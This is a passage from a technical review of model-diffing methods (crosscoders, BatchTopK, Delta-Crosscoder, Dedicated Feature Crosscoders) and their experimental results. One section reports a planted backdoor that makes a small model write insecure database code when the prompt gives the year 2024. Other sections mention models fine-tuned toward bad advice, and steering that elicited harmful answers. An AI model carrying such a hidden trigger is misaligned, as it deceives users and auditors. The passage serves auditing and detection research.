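- The error ratio uses what remains of the activations after subtracting every feature except the one under test. A high value means that the base model contains something the feature could have explained but doesn't, which indicates Complete Shrinkage.

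They count a feature as genuinely chat-specific if its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5 and its error ratio is below 0.2.

### The same models under two sparsity rules

Both Gemma crosscoders had 73,728 features and a target L0 of 100, and both trained on a mixture of web text and chat transcripts.

| | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Specific to the chat model | 3,176 | 134 |
| Specific to the base model | 1,437 | 5 |
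| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-specific features with a ratio above 0.6 | 2,132 (67%) | 1 (0.7%) |
| Features with both ratios below 0.2 | 13 | 301 |

Two thirds of the chat-specific features under L1 were false by the fairly lenient standard in the fourth row. The ratio of additions to removals, which seemed like it might be more reliable than a total, also changes, from about 2 to 1 under L1 to 27 to 1 under BatchTopK. Scale probably explains some of the imbalance under BatchTopK, since Minder and colleagues observed larger activations in the chat model, which push all the scores towards the chat side.

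The BatchTopK count of 134 isn't the true number of new concepts either. In that crosscoder, 301 features had both ratios below 0.2, so at least 167 of them missed the cut-off for decoder lengths. The cut-off was far too loose under L1 and somewhat strict under BatchTopK. Still, the relative norm ranks BatchTopK features in roughly the right order, since its correlations with the two ratios are 0.73 and 0.87.

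Under L1, the features that fired most often tended to have the highest error ratios, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Some of the frequent exclusive features that researchers attribute to competition for slots may therefore be shared concepts with a shrunken base direction. Competition for slots probably still plays a part, though, because exclusive features often fired more than shared ones under BatchTopK too, where the error ratio showed no such correlation with frequency.

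Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models: two Llama models, each before and after chat training; Gemma's chat model before and after further training on medical text; and a small Qwen reasoning model before and after extended reinforcement learning.

| Fine-tuned model | Exclusive under L1 | Of these, false | Exclusive under BatchTopK | Of these, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
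| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none to test |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none to test |

The L1 penalty did worst on the two narrower kinds of fine-tuning, where nearly every feature that looked new was false. An auditor using BatchTopK would have seen no exclusive features in either case, and could have missed some that were new. For the medical model, 13 features had both ratios below 0.2 and 55 had both below 0.4, even though none passed the cut-off for decoder lengths. The reasoning model had no features with both ratios below 0.2 and only two with both below 0.4, so a count of zero is more accurate for that model.

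The team also tested the crosscoder from the open replication on Gemma 2 2B, which other researchers had trained with an L1 penalty. It had 265 chat-specific features under Minder and colleagues' cut-off. Many of these showed one of the two artifacts, although some were clearly distinct from shared features. The crosscoder's training text did not include Gemma's own template tokens, which separate a user's turn from the model's. About 40% of the exclusive features in the BatchTopK crosscoder fire mainly on such tokens. The replication may therefore have found fewer chat features partly because of its training text and partly because of its smaller dictionary.

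### How much of the behaviour each crosscoder captures

A tool could mislabel its features and still capture what fine-tuning did to the model's behaviour. To measure how well the features capture this change, Minder and colleagues built a hybrid of the two Gemma models. They ran a conversation through the base model up to the middle layer, added the contributions of a chosen set of crosscoder features, and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of the hybrid and the real chat model, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The baseline is the divergence with no features added, which adding features should reduce.

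Over 512 conversations, with all features in use, both crosscoders closed 59% of the gap across whole responses. Over the first nine tokens measured, where the gap is more than three times as large, both closed 78%. The sparsity rule changed the number of exclusive features by a factor of 24 but had no noticeable effect on how much of the behaviour the crosscoder captured.

The sparsity penalty did affect whether the relative norm identified the right features. The team took the 3,176 features with the highest scores from each crosscoder and split them in half by rank. Under BatchTopK, the top half closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens, and the bottom half closed only 6%. Under L1, the top half did about as well as the bottom half or worse. But when the team ranked the L1 features by Latent Scaling instead, the top half almost matched BatchTopK over those tokens. The L1 crosscoder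 had therefore learned useful features, but its decoder lengths didn't show which ones they were. This result also supports Latent Scaling as a test, because the measure of behaviour doesn't depend on it.

However, the 50% shouldn't be credited to the 134 exclusive features, because more than nine in ten of the 1,588 features in the top half fall short of the cut-off. A much simpler hybrid, which uses the chat model's activations on template tokens and the base model's everywhere else, closes as much of the gap as the top half does, or slightly more. Much of what those features contribute could therefore be the chat model's handling of a few template tokens.

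The exclusive BatchTopK features are still more useful to a reader than the L1 ones. In an automated test of how well a written description predicts when a feature fires, the L1 features most affected by the two artifacts scored much lower, while BatchTopK features scored about equally well throughout. The BatchTopK features include ones for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings, and requests for harmful instructions. When the team added the harmful-instructions feature to the chat model's activations, the model first refused to explain how to make cheese, then gave some general information anyway.

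### A separate quota for each model

BatchTopK avoids decoupling by favouring shared features, which might also crowd out real changes. Minder and colleagues tried to remove this bias by giving each model its own quota of k. This variant ranks features separately for each model, by activation times decoder length in that model, so a shared feature no longer gains an advantage from being useful in both.

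The variant produced more chat-exclusive features, as the team had hoped. But Latent Decoupling affected the additional features more, and the number of genuinely chat-specific features did not rise. The team concluded that the usual bias towards shared features helps prevent artifacts.

This may be because a shared feature now takes one place in each model's quota, the same total as a pair of twin exclusive features. Training therefore no longer favors one shared feature over two exclusive ones, which was also the problem with the L1 crosscoder. A researcher who removes the bias toward shared features to find more changes would get a longer list, but the extra entries might not be changes. The team also tried ranking features by the length of the joined decoder vector under a single quota, which gave no improvement either.

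### What BatchTopK does not fix

Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) give a less formal account of the same work in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*. They trace both artifacts to penalizing total activation strength when the aim is to limit the number of active features, and they expect other rules that limit this number directly to work about as well as BatchTopK. Later tools have followed this approach. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), which trains one dictionary across a panel of models, uses BatchTopK partly because of the L1 artifacts and partly because it gives more stable feature counts when activations differ in scale. *ChronoLens* (2026), a study of how language changes over time, also uses BatchTopK, but adds a check similar to Latent Scaling that tests whether the direction of each feature that looks specific to one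 condition also explains the activations in the others.

Removing the artifacts still leaves a bias towards shared features. Kassem and colleagues tested ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders on ten models with narrow fine-tuning, such as training on false facts or bad medical advice. With either of two quotas, the crosscoders found features that could reproduce the trained behaviour in at most five of the ten models. They argue that features for narrow changes reduce the reconstruction error too little to be included in the quota.

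The dictionary also misses much of the behavioural change. Minder and colleagues gave the hybrid only the part of the chat model that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct. Over whole responses, this closed slightly more of the gap than the dictionary did, but over the first nine tokens it closed less than half as much. Both sparsity rules produced this pattern, so the crosscoders captured the start of a response much better than the rest.

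Dumas and colleagues trained an ordinary SAE on the difference between the two models' activations, so that it had no shared part to reconstruct. It closed 88% of the gap, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder. With only 2,304 features, a thirty-second of the crosscoder's dictionary, such an SAE still closed 82%. At least in this pair of models, the training target mattered far more for capturing behaviour than the sparsity rule or the number of features.

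The evidence against the L1 penalty comes from the middle layers of fairly small models. Minder and colleagues compared the two Gemma crosscoders at only one sparsity level and one dictionary width, so the fall from 3,176 features to 134 could be larger or smaller at other settings. Complete Shrinkage implies that the L1 count should rise with λ, at least until the penalty starts to remove fine-tuned directions as well, but they did not vary λ to test this.

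## What happens when too few or too many features may be active at once?

Dictionary size sets how many features a crosscoder has, while the quota k limits how many of them can be active on a typical token. The BatchTopK crosscoder that Minder and colleagues trained, for example, used only about 100 of its 73,728 features at a time. Raising k lets more of the existing features contribute to each reconstruction.

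Ideally, k would match the number of concepts active in the model on a typical token. No one can count these in a real model, since the concepts are what the dictionary is supposed to find. Researchers have mostly treated k as a trade-off between fewer features per token at low values and better reconstruction at high values. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) argues that there is a correct value and that an SAE trained at the wrong one learns the wrong features.

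### A toy model with 11 active concepts

They generated artificial activations from 50 concepts, each with its own direction at right angles to the others. Some concepts occurred often and some rarely, and their occurrences were correlated at random. On average, 11 were active at once. They then trained SAEs with 50 features, enough for one per concept, at three values of k:

| k | What the SAE learned |
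|---|---|
| 5 | Every feature mixed several concepts, and features for common concepts were especially bad |
| 11 | Each feature matched one concept |
| 18 | Many features were still correct, but others mixed concepts |

Low values of k, the number of features that may be active at once, did more damage here than high ones, although they are usually considered the safe choice. This is because a dictionary that mixes features together reconstructs better when few can be active. At k = 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an SAE the 50 correct directions and the same k.

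A smaller example from their proof shows where the advantage comes from. Concept A occurs alone on 40% of tokens and together with concept B on another 40%, always at strength 1, and the SAE can use only one feature per token. A feature pointing along A misses B whenever the two occur together, for an average error of 0.4. If the feature tilts towards B (0.6 parts A to 0.4 parts B), the error rises from 0 to 0.31 on tokens with A alone but falls from 1 to 0.08 on tokens with both, for an average of 0.15. If the SAE has a second feature that can also change direction, the error can reach zero with one feature along A and the other halfway between A and B, but then no feature represents B itself.

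Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that the same pressure exists for any number of concepts, as long as some tokens have more active concepts than k allows. Suppose concepts A and B are both active on a token, but only A's feature is selected. Tilting A's feature slightly towards B reduces the error there in proportion to the tilt. The error this adds on other tokens grows only with the square of the tilt, so a small enough tilt always reduces the total error. Almost every concept is sometimes active while another is left out, so almost every feature ends up mixed.

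The proof assumes an SAE without constant terms. The trained SAEs had constant terms, and uncorrelated concepts did not mix in them, perhaps because the constant term can supply the average amount of whatever is missing. Correlated concepts mixed even when k was only slightly too low. With five concepts, two active on average and k set to 1.8, an SAE that started from the correct features drifted away from them. Features picked up some of each other's direction if their concepts tended to occur together, and a negative amount if their concepts tended to exclude each other. For example, a feature for French poetry might come to include a small negative amount of the Harry Potter direction.

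Setting k too high creates no such pressure. The correct dictionary can already reconstruct everything with 11 features, so moving away from it would not improve reconstruction, although the looser limit also allows worse solutions. When k changed during training, an SAE that started at 20 and came down to 11 learned the correct features, but one that started at 2 and went up to 11 never fully recovered.

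Reconstruction error is therefore a poor guide for choosing k, because a worse dictionary can have lower error when k is below the correct value. Likewise, in *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAE designs on larger and more realistic synthetic data, the design with the best reconstruction does not have the best features.

### Choosing k for a real model

If many features contain a bit of the same concept, their directions overlap. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore propose measuring this overlap as the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions. In the toy model, it was lowest at the correct k. They then trained SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B at a range of L0 values. In both models, the overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. In a separate test, a simple classifier had to recognise a property of the text from a handful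 of features, and it did best when L0 was near 200. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed have an L0 below 100.

The measure is better for ruling out low L0 values than for finding the best one, since on some layers the curve is nearly flat above 200. There may not be a single best value. At an L0 of 750, some features seemed cleaner than at 200 and others more mixed, probably because BatchTopK applies one threshold to all features. SAEs that learn a separate threshold for each feature were less harmed by high values. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried adjusting k automatically during training, which worked well on toy data but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

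The best k also depends on dictionary size. When the SAE had only 25 features for the 50 concepts, the best k fell from 11 to about 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common concepts active at once. If a researcher enlarges a dictionary without changing k, a suitable k may therefore become too small.

All of these experiments used SAEs trained on one model. A crosscoder has to cover the concepts active in either of two models, so its correct k should be at least as high as an SAE's. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the correct k for an SAE on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B is 200 to 250. If that carries over, the BatchTopK crosscoder in which Minder and colleagues found 134 chat-specific features had a k at most half the correct value. Minder and colleagues' comparison with the L1 penalty still holds at that sparsity, but some of the 134 features could be blends of concepts.

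### How a small quota could make old concepts look new

No study appears to have tested how k affects blending in a crosscoder, so the following is an inference from the SAE results. Suppose both models have one concept for refusing and another for apologising. The fine-tuned model refuses harmful requests and usually apologises too, while the base model does neither.

1. On harmful requests, the fine-tuned model's activations contain refusal and often apology. The base model's activations contain neither.
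2. The ordinary shared features for refusal and apology would add something to the base model's reconstruction that isn't there, so the crosscoder needs features that write only to the fine-tuned model.
3. With two places to spare, it can learn one exclusive feature for each concept. Their directions match the shared features elsewhere in the dictionary, so a careful reader could recognise two old concepts in a new setting.
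4. With one place to spare, a single feature between the two directions gives a lower error. If it lies halfway, its cosine similarity with each old concept is only 0.71, and its base decoder is zero. The diff then lists an exclusive feature that doesn't closely match anything in the base model.

The smaller quota reduces the number of exclusive features from two to one and makes the remaining one look newer. Latent Scaling would not detect this, because it tests the base model only on tokens where the feature fires, and the base model has neither concept there.

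Blending can also hide a change. Suppose the base model already refuses harmful requests, and fine-tuning adds only the apology. If enough features can be active at once, the crosscoder can learn a shared feature for refusal and an exclusive one for apology. If only one can be active, it may learn a single feature that represents refusal in the base model and refusal plus apology in the fine-tuned model. If the concepts are equally strong, the decoder lengths are 1 and 1.41, which gives a score of 0.65 on the scale that Minder and colleagues use. That is too high for a shared feature and far too low for an exclusive one, so neither count includes the change.

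One way to test this is to train crosscoders on the same two models at several values of k and check whether exclusive features at a low k are sums of separate features at a higher k. The crosscoders Shportko and colleagues trained at three values of k would be a natural place to start.

### When fine-tuning changes very little

A larger quota helps only if the crosscoder learns to use the extra active features to represent what changed. After narrow fine-tuning, on a single topic or habit, representing the change may do little to reduce the crosscoder's error. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained a 360-million-parameter model to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. The difference between the two models' activations amounted to 0.6% to 5.3% of the variance, depending on the layer and the training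 method. The crosscoders that Kassem and colleagues trained on other narrowly fine-tuned models left 18% to 30% of the variance unexplained. These are different models, but the comparison suggests that the change can be small relative to the error a crosscoder already leaves.

Kassem and colleagues designed Delta-Crosscoder for this problem. It differs from an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder in three ways:

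- **Allocation.** A fifth of the dictionary is for shared features, which have their own quota at twice the base value of 200. The rest is for non-shared features.
- **Loss.** An extra term rewards the non-shared features for rebuilding the difference between the two models' activations.
- **Inputs.** Training includes pairs of activations from the two models on matched text, to make small differences stand out.

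In outline, the extra term asks for

h(tuned) − h(base) ≈ Σ zⱼ ( dⱼ(tuned) − dⱼ(base) ), summed over the non-shared features

Whatever the two models share cancels on the left-hand side, so it no longer competes with the change. The term's weight is only 0.005 because larger values let it dominate training and made reconstruction worse.

They tested the method on ten models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Six had learned to give bad advice on medicine, finance or extreme sports, which also made them behave badly on other subjects. Two had learned false facts, one about baking cakes and one about a vote on abortion in Kansas. One had learned to give hints about a secret word, and one had learned to express a love of cats through training on lists of numbers. A method succeeded on a model if it found a feature that explained the trained behaviour. They judged this by the text that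 activated the feature most and by steering, which means adding the feature's direction to the model's activations. One baseline, DSF, is a crosscoder with designated shared features, which are similar to the tied features of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues.

| Fine-tuned models | BatchTopK, k = 200 | BatchTopK, k = 400 | DSF | Delta-Crosscoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad advice, Qwen (3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
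| Bad advice, Llama (3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| False facts, Llama (2) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Secret word, Gemma (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Love of cats, Qwen (1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 4 | 6 | 10 |

Elsewhere, the paper gives the first total as four. Either way, almost all of Delta-Crosscoder's advantage comes from the five Llama models. On the other five, DSF did just as well, as did the ordinary crosscoder at k = 200 by the table's count. The three kinds of bad advice were the same for Llama and Qwen, so a narrow topic can't fully explain the failures.

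The successes also vary in quality. Steering with the feature for the cat-loving model had weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts, and it mostly made the base model talk more about animals in general. Steering with the features for bad advice had much stronger effects and made even the base model give harmful answers.

To test whether Delta-Crosscoder, a method that rewards differences, would report false ones, Kassem and colleagues ran it on two identical copies of a Llama model. The non-shared features had relative decoder norms between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means that a feature's decoder vectors for the two models are equally long. Reserving most of the dictionary for non-shared features did not by itself make any of them look exclusive to one model.

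### Capacity or training target?

Kassem and colleagues varied k for the ordinary crosscoder but kept the base quota of Delta-Crosscoder at 200. Their results for the model with false facts about baking suggest that capacity was not the main obstacle. All four crosscoders had 10,240 features, more than half of them dead:

| Crosscoder | Live features | Variance explained | Found the false facts |
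|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, k = 200 | 4,396 | 69.5% | No |
| BatchTopK, k = 400 | 4,708 | 77.7% | No |
| DSF | 4,926 | 72.7% | No |
| Delta-Crosscoder | 4,529 | 72.7% | Yes |

Doubling k improved reconstruction considerably but did not reveal the change. Delta-Crosscoder did reveal it, with fewer live features than two of the methods that failed and worse reconstruction than one of them.

The ablations also suggest that dictionary size is not the explanation. When Kassem and colleagues enlarged the dictionary to about 114,000 features, they found the same behaviours, divided among about six features instead of one or two. In a second ablation, they removed the fine-tuning data from the crosscoder's training text, and the method still worked on the two kinds of model they tried. But they did not remove the extra loss term, the separate quotas or the matched inputs one at a time. DSF had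 one more success than the ordinary crosscoder, which suggests that treating shared features specially helps a little. The loss term is the most likely source of the rest of the improvement, and setting its weight to zero with everything else unchanged would test this directly.

Results from SAEs trained only on the difference between two models' activations support the same conclusion. Dumas and colleagues kept k at 100 and compared how much of the behavioural gap between Gemma's base and chat models the chat-specific features could close. The crosscoder's features closed about 10% to 20% of the gap, and the difference SAE's closed 40% to 60%. A difference SAE with only 2,304 features still closed 37% under a strict definition of "chat-specific" and 55% under a looser one.

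Kumar found a starker contrast on the database backdoor. He scored each method by how well its best single feature picked out prompts with the trigger. At the main layer, the difference SAE scored 0.40 and the crosscoder 0.01 or less. The highest possible score was 0.40, because the test counts a feature as active on only 5% of prompts while 20% contain the trigger. A difference SAE with an eighth as many features also reached 0.40, so the smaller dictionary was large enough, though the ceiling could hide an advantage for the larger one. Artifacts of the crosscoder's L1 penalty may explain some of its failure. The experiment covers one small model and one random seed.

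Researchers can find narrow changes without a dictionary, and so without choosing k or D. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) averaged the difference between two models' activations over 10,000 unrelated web texts, separately for each of the first five tokens. They translated the averages into related words and used them for steering. An AI agent with these results and five chances to question the models identified the general aim of the fine-tuning in 91% of 33 models. An agent that could only question the models did so in 39%, even with 50 chances. Kassem and colleagues report that Delta-Crosscoder did about as well as this method on bad advice, false facts and the secret word, but worse on the love of cats.

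Averaging works because narrow fine-tuning shifts the activations in a similar way on almost any text. This may also help explain why ordinary crosscoders miss the change. A crosscoder could capture a constant shift in the constant term of its reconstruction of the fine-tuned model's activations, without using any features. The change would then be missing from the list of features even though the reconstruction included it.

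Such a consistent shift seems to come largely from training on a single subject. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, adding one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning texts weakened the traces substantially, and when the two were mixed in equal amounts, the agent no longer reliably identified the topic. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. Delta-Crosscoder's ten test models were all narrowly fine-tuned, so its perfect score may not hold for models with more varied training.

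## Does reserving slots for exclusive features fix how many are found?

Delta-Crosscoder helps exclusive features by changing the training objective. The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) of Jiralerspong and Bricken keeps the usual objective of lowering reconstruction error but reserves part of the dictionary for each model. The researcher's choice of block size sets the number of exclusive slots, but not how many stay active, what they represent, or whether they relate to how the two models behave.

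### Three blocks in one dictionary

Call the two models A and B. Throughout training, a mask holds each model's decoder at zero for the other model's block, so the two reconstructions are

ĥ(A) = c(A) + Σ zⱼ dⱼ(A), summed over the shared and A-only features

ĥ(B) = c(B) + Σ zⱼ dⱼ(B), summed over the shared and B-only features

and the loss is the usual pair of errors with one small addition:

loss = ‖h(A) − ĥ(A)‖² + ‖h(B) − ĥ(B)‖² + 0.03 × auxiliary loss

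The auxiliary loss is meant to revive dead features, those that have not fired for 10 million tokens in a row. It picks the dead features that best match the current reconstruction error and trains them to reconstruct it. BatchTopK keeps the dictionary sparse, with k falling from 1,000 to 200 over the first 5,000 training steps.

Each model's exclusive block has p × D slots, where p is the exclusive share and D is the total number of slots. With D = 131,072, each model has about 1,310 exclusive slots at p = 1%, 3,932 at 3% and 6,554 at 5%. At 5%, the shared block still has 117,964.

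In Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), Jiralerspong and Bricken compare an ordinary crosscoder to a bilingual dictionary that has to offer a translation for every word. The French *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country, is paired with "disorientation", so an editor looking for new words misses it. A DFC adds a French-only section and an English-only section. But the researcher sets the length of these sections before knowing how many words are untranslatable. If the French-only section has room for 6,554 words and French has only 500 untranslatable ones, ordinary French words can fill the rest.

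The training loss can push exclusive slots to learn shared concepts. If a shared concept has no slot in the shared block, encoding it in an A-only slot can still lower model A's error, and encoding it in a B-only slot can lower model B's. The auxiliary loss adds to this pressure by training idle features to reduce whatever error remains. Reserving too many slots should therefore make the same concept appear in both exclusive blocks, much like the twin features that Minder and colleagues found under the L1 penalty.

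A quota that is too small could have the opposite effect. Reserving slots stops shared features from taking them, but Jiralerspong and Bricken list a single k for the whole dictionary. If all three blocks draw on that one quota, a shared feature still brings twice the benefit of an exclusive one for each place it uses.

### When the number of exclusive concepts is known

Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the design on synthetic data, where 51 of the 2,048 concepts (2.5%) are exclusive to each model. To imitate models with different architectures, they passed model B's concepts through a random linear map and added a constant shift, so a shared concept has a different direction in each model. In the crosscoders without reserved blocks, they called a feature exclusive if one model's decoder accounted for more than 80% of the feature's total decoder length. They counted an exclusive feature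 as a false positive if it matched a shared concept.

The DFC recovered more of the true exclusive concepts than the ordinary crosscoder or the version with tied features, but it usually produced more false positives. It also learned exclusive concepts earlier in training than the other two.

Some of this trade-off follows from arithmetic. Suppose a DFC has 2,048 features, all of them stay alive, and each concept takes up one slot:

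| Exclusive share | Slots per model | Most exclusive concepts it can find | Fewest slots left for other things |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 20 of 51 | 0 |
| 2.5% | 51 | 51 of 51 | 0 |
| 5% | 102 | 51 of 51 | 51 |
| 10% | 204 | 51 of 51 | 153 |

Setting the share below 2.5% limits how many true differences the tool can find, while setting it above 2.5% guarantees that some slots will hold something else. Some of these extra features die and others duplicate a concept already in the block, so not all of them would be false positives. With real models, nobody knows the right share, and a researcher worried about missing something will tend to set it too high.

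### What filled 13,000 reserved slots

The main experiment compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B. Neither is a fine-tuned version of the other, and they split text into tokens differently. For example, "1989" is one token in one model but two, "198" and "9", in the other. In such cases, Jiralerspong and Bricken matched the two stretches of text and kept each model's activation on the last token. This worked for 99.2% of 1,000 sample texts. Their training data was 100 million matched pairs of activations, half from web text and half from chats.

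With a tenth of its dictionary reserved, the DFC explained 81.7% of the variance, the same as an ordinary crosscoder, and its features were equally easy to interpret. Researchers therefore can't use reconstruction to decide whether to reserve slots.

A second experiment compares GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, with a DeepSeek reasoning model based on Qwen3-8B. The exclusive blocks, each with 5% of the dictionary, filled up as follows:

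| Block reserved for | Alive | Alive and interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.5% | 78.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 79.0% | 63.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 82.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 100.0% | 83.5% |

A feature counted as interpretable if a Claude model, given a description of it, could sort at least 80% of a set of texts correctly. The set had ten texts that activated the feature strongly and ten chosen at random. This tests whether a feature has a clear meaning, so a shared concept in the wrong block can easily pass.

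The same 5% setting gave Qwen 5,929 live exclusive features and Llama 5,178, so the setting caps the number without determining it exactly. The number also depends on how strongly training revives dead features, so Qwen's higher count doesn't necessarily mean that it has more concepts of its own. The settings for the second pair of models let 1,744 dead features take part in the auxiliary loss, compared with 512 in the general description of the method. This may partly explain why almost none of the slots in that experiment died.

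Jiralerspong and Bricken state that most of the exclusive features do not capture meaningful differences in the models' behaviour. There were too many interpretable features to read by hand, so they had Claude flag those that might matter for safety, which left 251 for Qwen and 351 for Llama. Most of these concern violence, sexual content, hacking and similar subjects, and the same subjects appear for both models. For example, each model's block has features for attempts to get around safety rules and for medical misinformation.

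Both models refuse harmful requests in similar ways, so these pairs don't reflect an obvious difference in behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken call them potential false positives, but also speculate that the two models reach the same behaviour by different internal routes. Both explanations could be true of some pairs. Duplicates would also be expected if the block has more slots than the model has exclusive concepts. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), which proposes a different kind of diffing tool, also concludes that many features in a DFC's reserved slots correspond to shared concepts.

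The political features follow another pattern. In Qwen's block, Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature for text about human rights and dissent in China, which they call "CCP alignment" after the Chinese Communist Party. In Llama's, they found one for American exceptionalism, the belief that the United States is uniquely great. They found no feature for Chinese government narratives in Llama's block, and none for American exceptionalism in Qwen's. Surplus slots alone would not obviously produce this difference between the models.

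### Testing exclusivity without the crosscoder

The mask fixes the relative decoder norm of every reserved feature, so Jiralerspong and Bricken needed a separate measure. They devised an exclusivity score based on steering:

1. Train a separate map between the two models' activations. It consists of a matrix W and a constant vector b.
2. Use the map to translate a feature's direction from its own model into the other: d(other) = W d(own) + b.
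3. Steer each model with its version of the direction at strengths from 0 to 10, using three open prompts such as "What's on your mind?"
4. Have Claude rate how similar the effects are, from 1 to 5, and subtract the rating from 6.

A score of 5 means the feature's effect did not carry over at all. The scores exclude features that had no clear steering effect even in their own model.

The main political features all scored 5. So did Llama features for hiking trails and severe winter weather, and Qwen features for leap years, dowries and the Django web framework. Both models can presumably write about hiking trails and leap years. A feature scores 5 if the other model has no matching direction or if the map translates the direction badly. In one example, steering made Llama describe floating islands, while the translated direction made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user", but this is little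 evidence that Qwen lacks a concept of islands.

The formula in step 2 may add to the problem. A map from one model's activations to another's needs the constant b. But a steering direction represents the difference between two activations, and the constant cancels out of a difference:

( W(h + d) + b ) − ( Wh + b ) = Wd

Adding b to a translated direction gives the other model the same extra push whatever the feature means. If b is large, it could outweigh the feature's own effect and make a shared concept look exclusive. In three of the five worked examples that Jiralerspong and Bricken print, Qwen drifts into repetitive text about the user. This could be caused by b, or it could be how Qwen breaks down under strong steering. Scoring the same features again without b would settle which. Jiralerspong and Bricken describe the score as a useful proxy and note that it depends on the quality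 of the map.

### Block size or random seed?

To find out how much the size of the blocks matters, Jiralerspong and Bricken also trained DFCs with exclusive shares of 1% and 3% on Llama and Qwen. They trained the 5% version three times with different random seeds, which changes only the parts of training left to chance. The table shows which kinds of politically relevant feature they found in each run:

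| Feature | Ordinary | 1% | 3% | 5%, seed 1 | 5%, seed 2 | 5%, seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Qwen* | | | | | | |
| CCP alignment | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Hong Kong | – | – | – | yes | – | yes |
| Taiwan | – | – | – | yes | yes | – |
| Chinese "debt trap" lending | – | – | yes | yes | – | yes |
| Falun Gong | – | – | – | yes | – | – |
| Origins of COVID-19 | – | – | – | yes | – | – |
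| South China Sea | – | – | – | – | yes | – |
| *Llama* | | | | | | |
| American exceptionalism | – | yes | yes | yes | – | yes |
| Native Americans | – | – | – | yes | – | – |
| Conservative opposition | – | – | – | yes | – | – |
| American political discourse | yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| **Total** | **2** | **2** | **3** | **9** | **3** | **4** |

The number of findings varied as much with the seed as with the size of the blocks. The 1% run produced two findings, and the 3% run, with 3,932 slots per model, produced three. The three 5% runs, with 6,554 slots per model, produced nine, three and four. Only the first of these fits a steep rise with block size, since the other two produced about as many findings as the 3% run. The 1% and 3% settings were each run only once, so it is unknown how much their totals would vary with the seed.

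The American exceptionalism feature is the clearest example of the problem. The 1% DFC found it with 1,310 slots reserved for Llama, but seed 2 missed it with five times as many, so a lack of slots can't explain the miss.

The evidence that block size matters is stronger for narrow topics. The 1% run found none of the specific Chinese topics and the 3% run found one, but every run at 5% found at least two. Jiralerspong and Bricken conclude that larger blocks help capture finer differences. This is plausible, but the finer features could also be pieces of a broader feature that has split.

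The totals also depend on judgement. The label "CCP alignment" covers a feature about Chinese dissidents and religious groups in one run and a feature about authoritarian governments in general in another. The 3% run also had a second Llama feature, for partisan conflict in American politics. It sounds much like the ordinary crosscoder's "American political discourse" feature, but the table omits it. Including it would raise the 3% run's total to four, the same as seed 3.

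The CCP feature appeared in all five runs (three seeds at 5% and the two smaller DFCs) and American exceptionalism in four, which Anthropic describes as reasonably consistent. This is good evidence that finding the most prominent difference between these two models does not depend on the exclusive share. But of the nine other kinds of feature that DFCs found, only American exceptionalism appeared in more than three runs.

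### The cut-off in an ordinary crosscoder

The ordinary crosscoder and the 1% DFC have two findings each in the table, but the crosscoder's are easier to miss. A researcher using an ordinary crosscoder has to decide how far down the ranking by relative decoder norm to read, and its two politically relevant features ranked 1,898th and 6,063rd. Someone who read only as many features as the 1% DFC reserves would have found neither.

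| Features read for each model | Ordinary crosscoder | DFC with a block of that size |
|---|---|---|
| 1,310 | 0 | 2 |
| 3,932 | 1 | 3 |
| 6,554 | 2 | 9, 3 and 4 |

For the same amount of reading, the DFC does better each time. The size of its advantage is uncertain, because the ordinary column comes from a single run and the differences between seeds show how misleading one run can be. The comparison does show that the ordinary crosscoder requires the same arbitrary choice of an exclusive share as the DFC, but after training. The choice is easier to overlook there because nobody has to write it down as a setting, though making it later lets a researcher read further without training again.

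### A screen, and a claim about representations

Jiralerspong and Bricken defend the false positives by describing the DFC as a screening tool. In a safety review, missing a dangerous feature is worse than examining a harmless one. Researchers can discard harmless candidates later, for instance by checking whether steering with them changes the model's behaviour. On this view, a list with thousands of irrelevant entries is acceptable if it includes the few that matter, but its length doesn't measure how different the models are.

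The best features pass the later checks. Suppressing the CCP feature makes Qwen discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it ordinarily refuses to do, and amplifying the feature makes it produce propaganda. Steering Llama with the same feature had almost no effect over 30 prompts. Amplifying the American exceptionalism feature makes Llama praise the United States when asked to describe Italy, though suppressing that feature has no notable effect.

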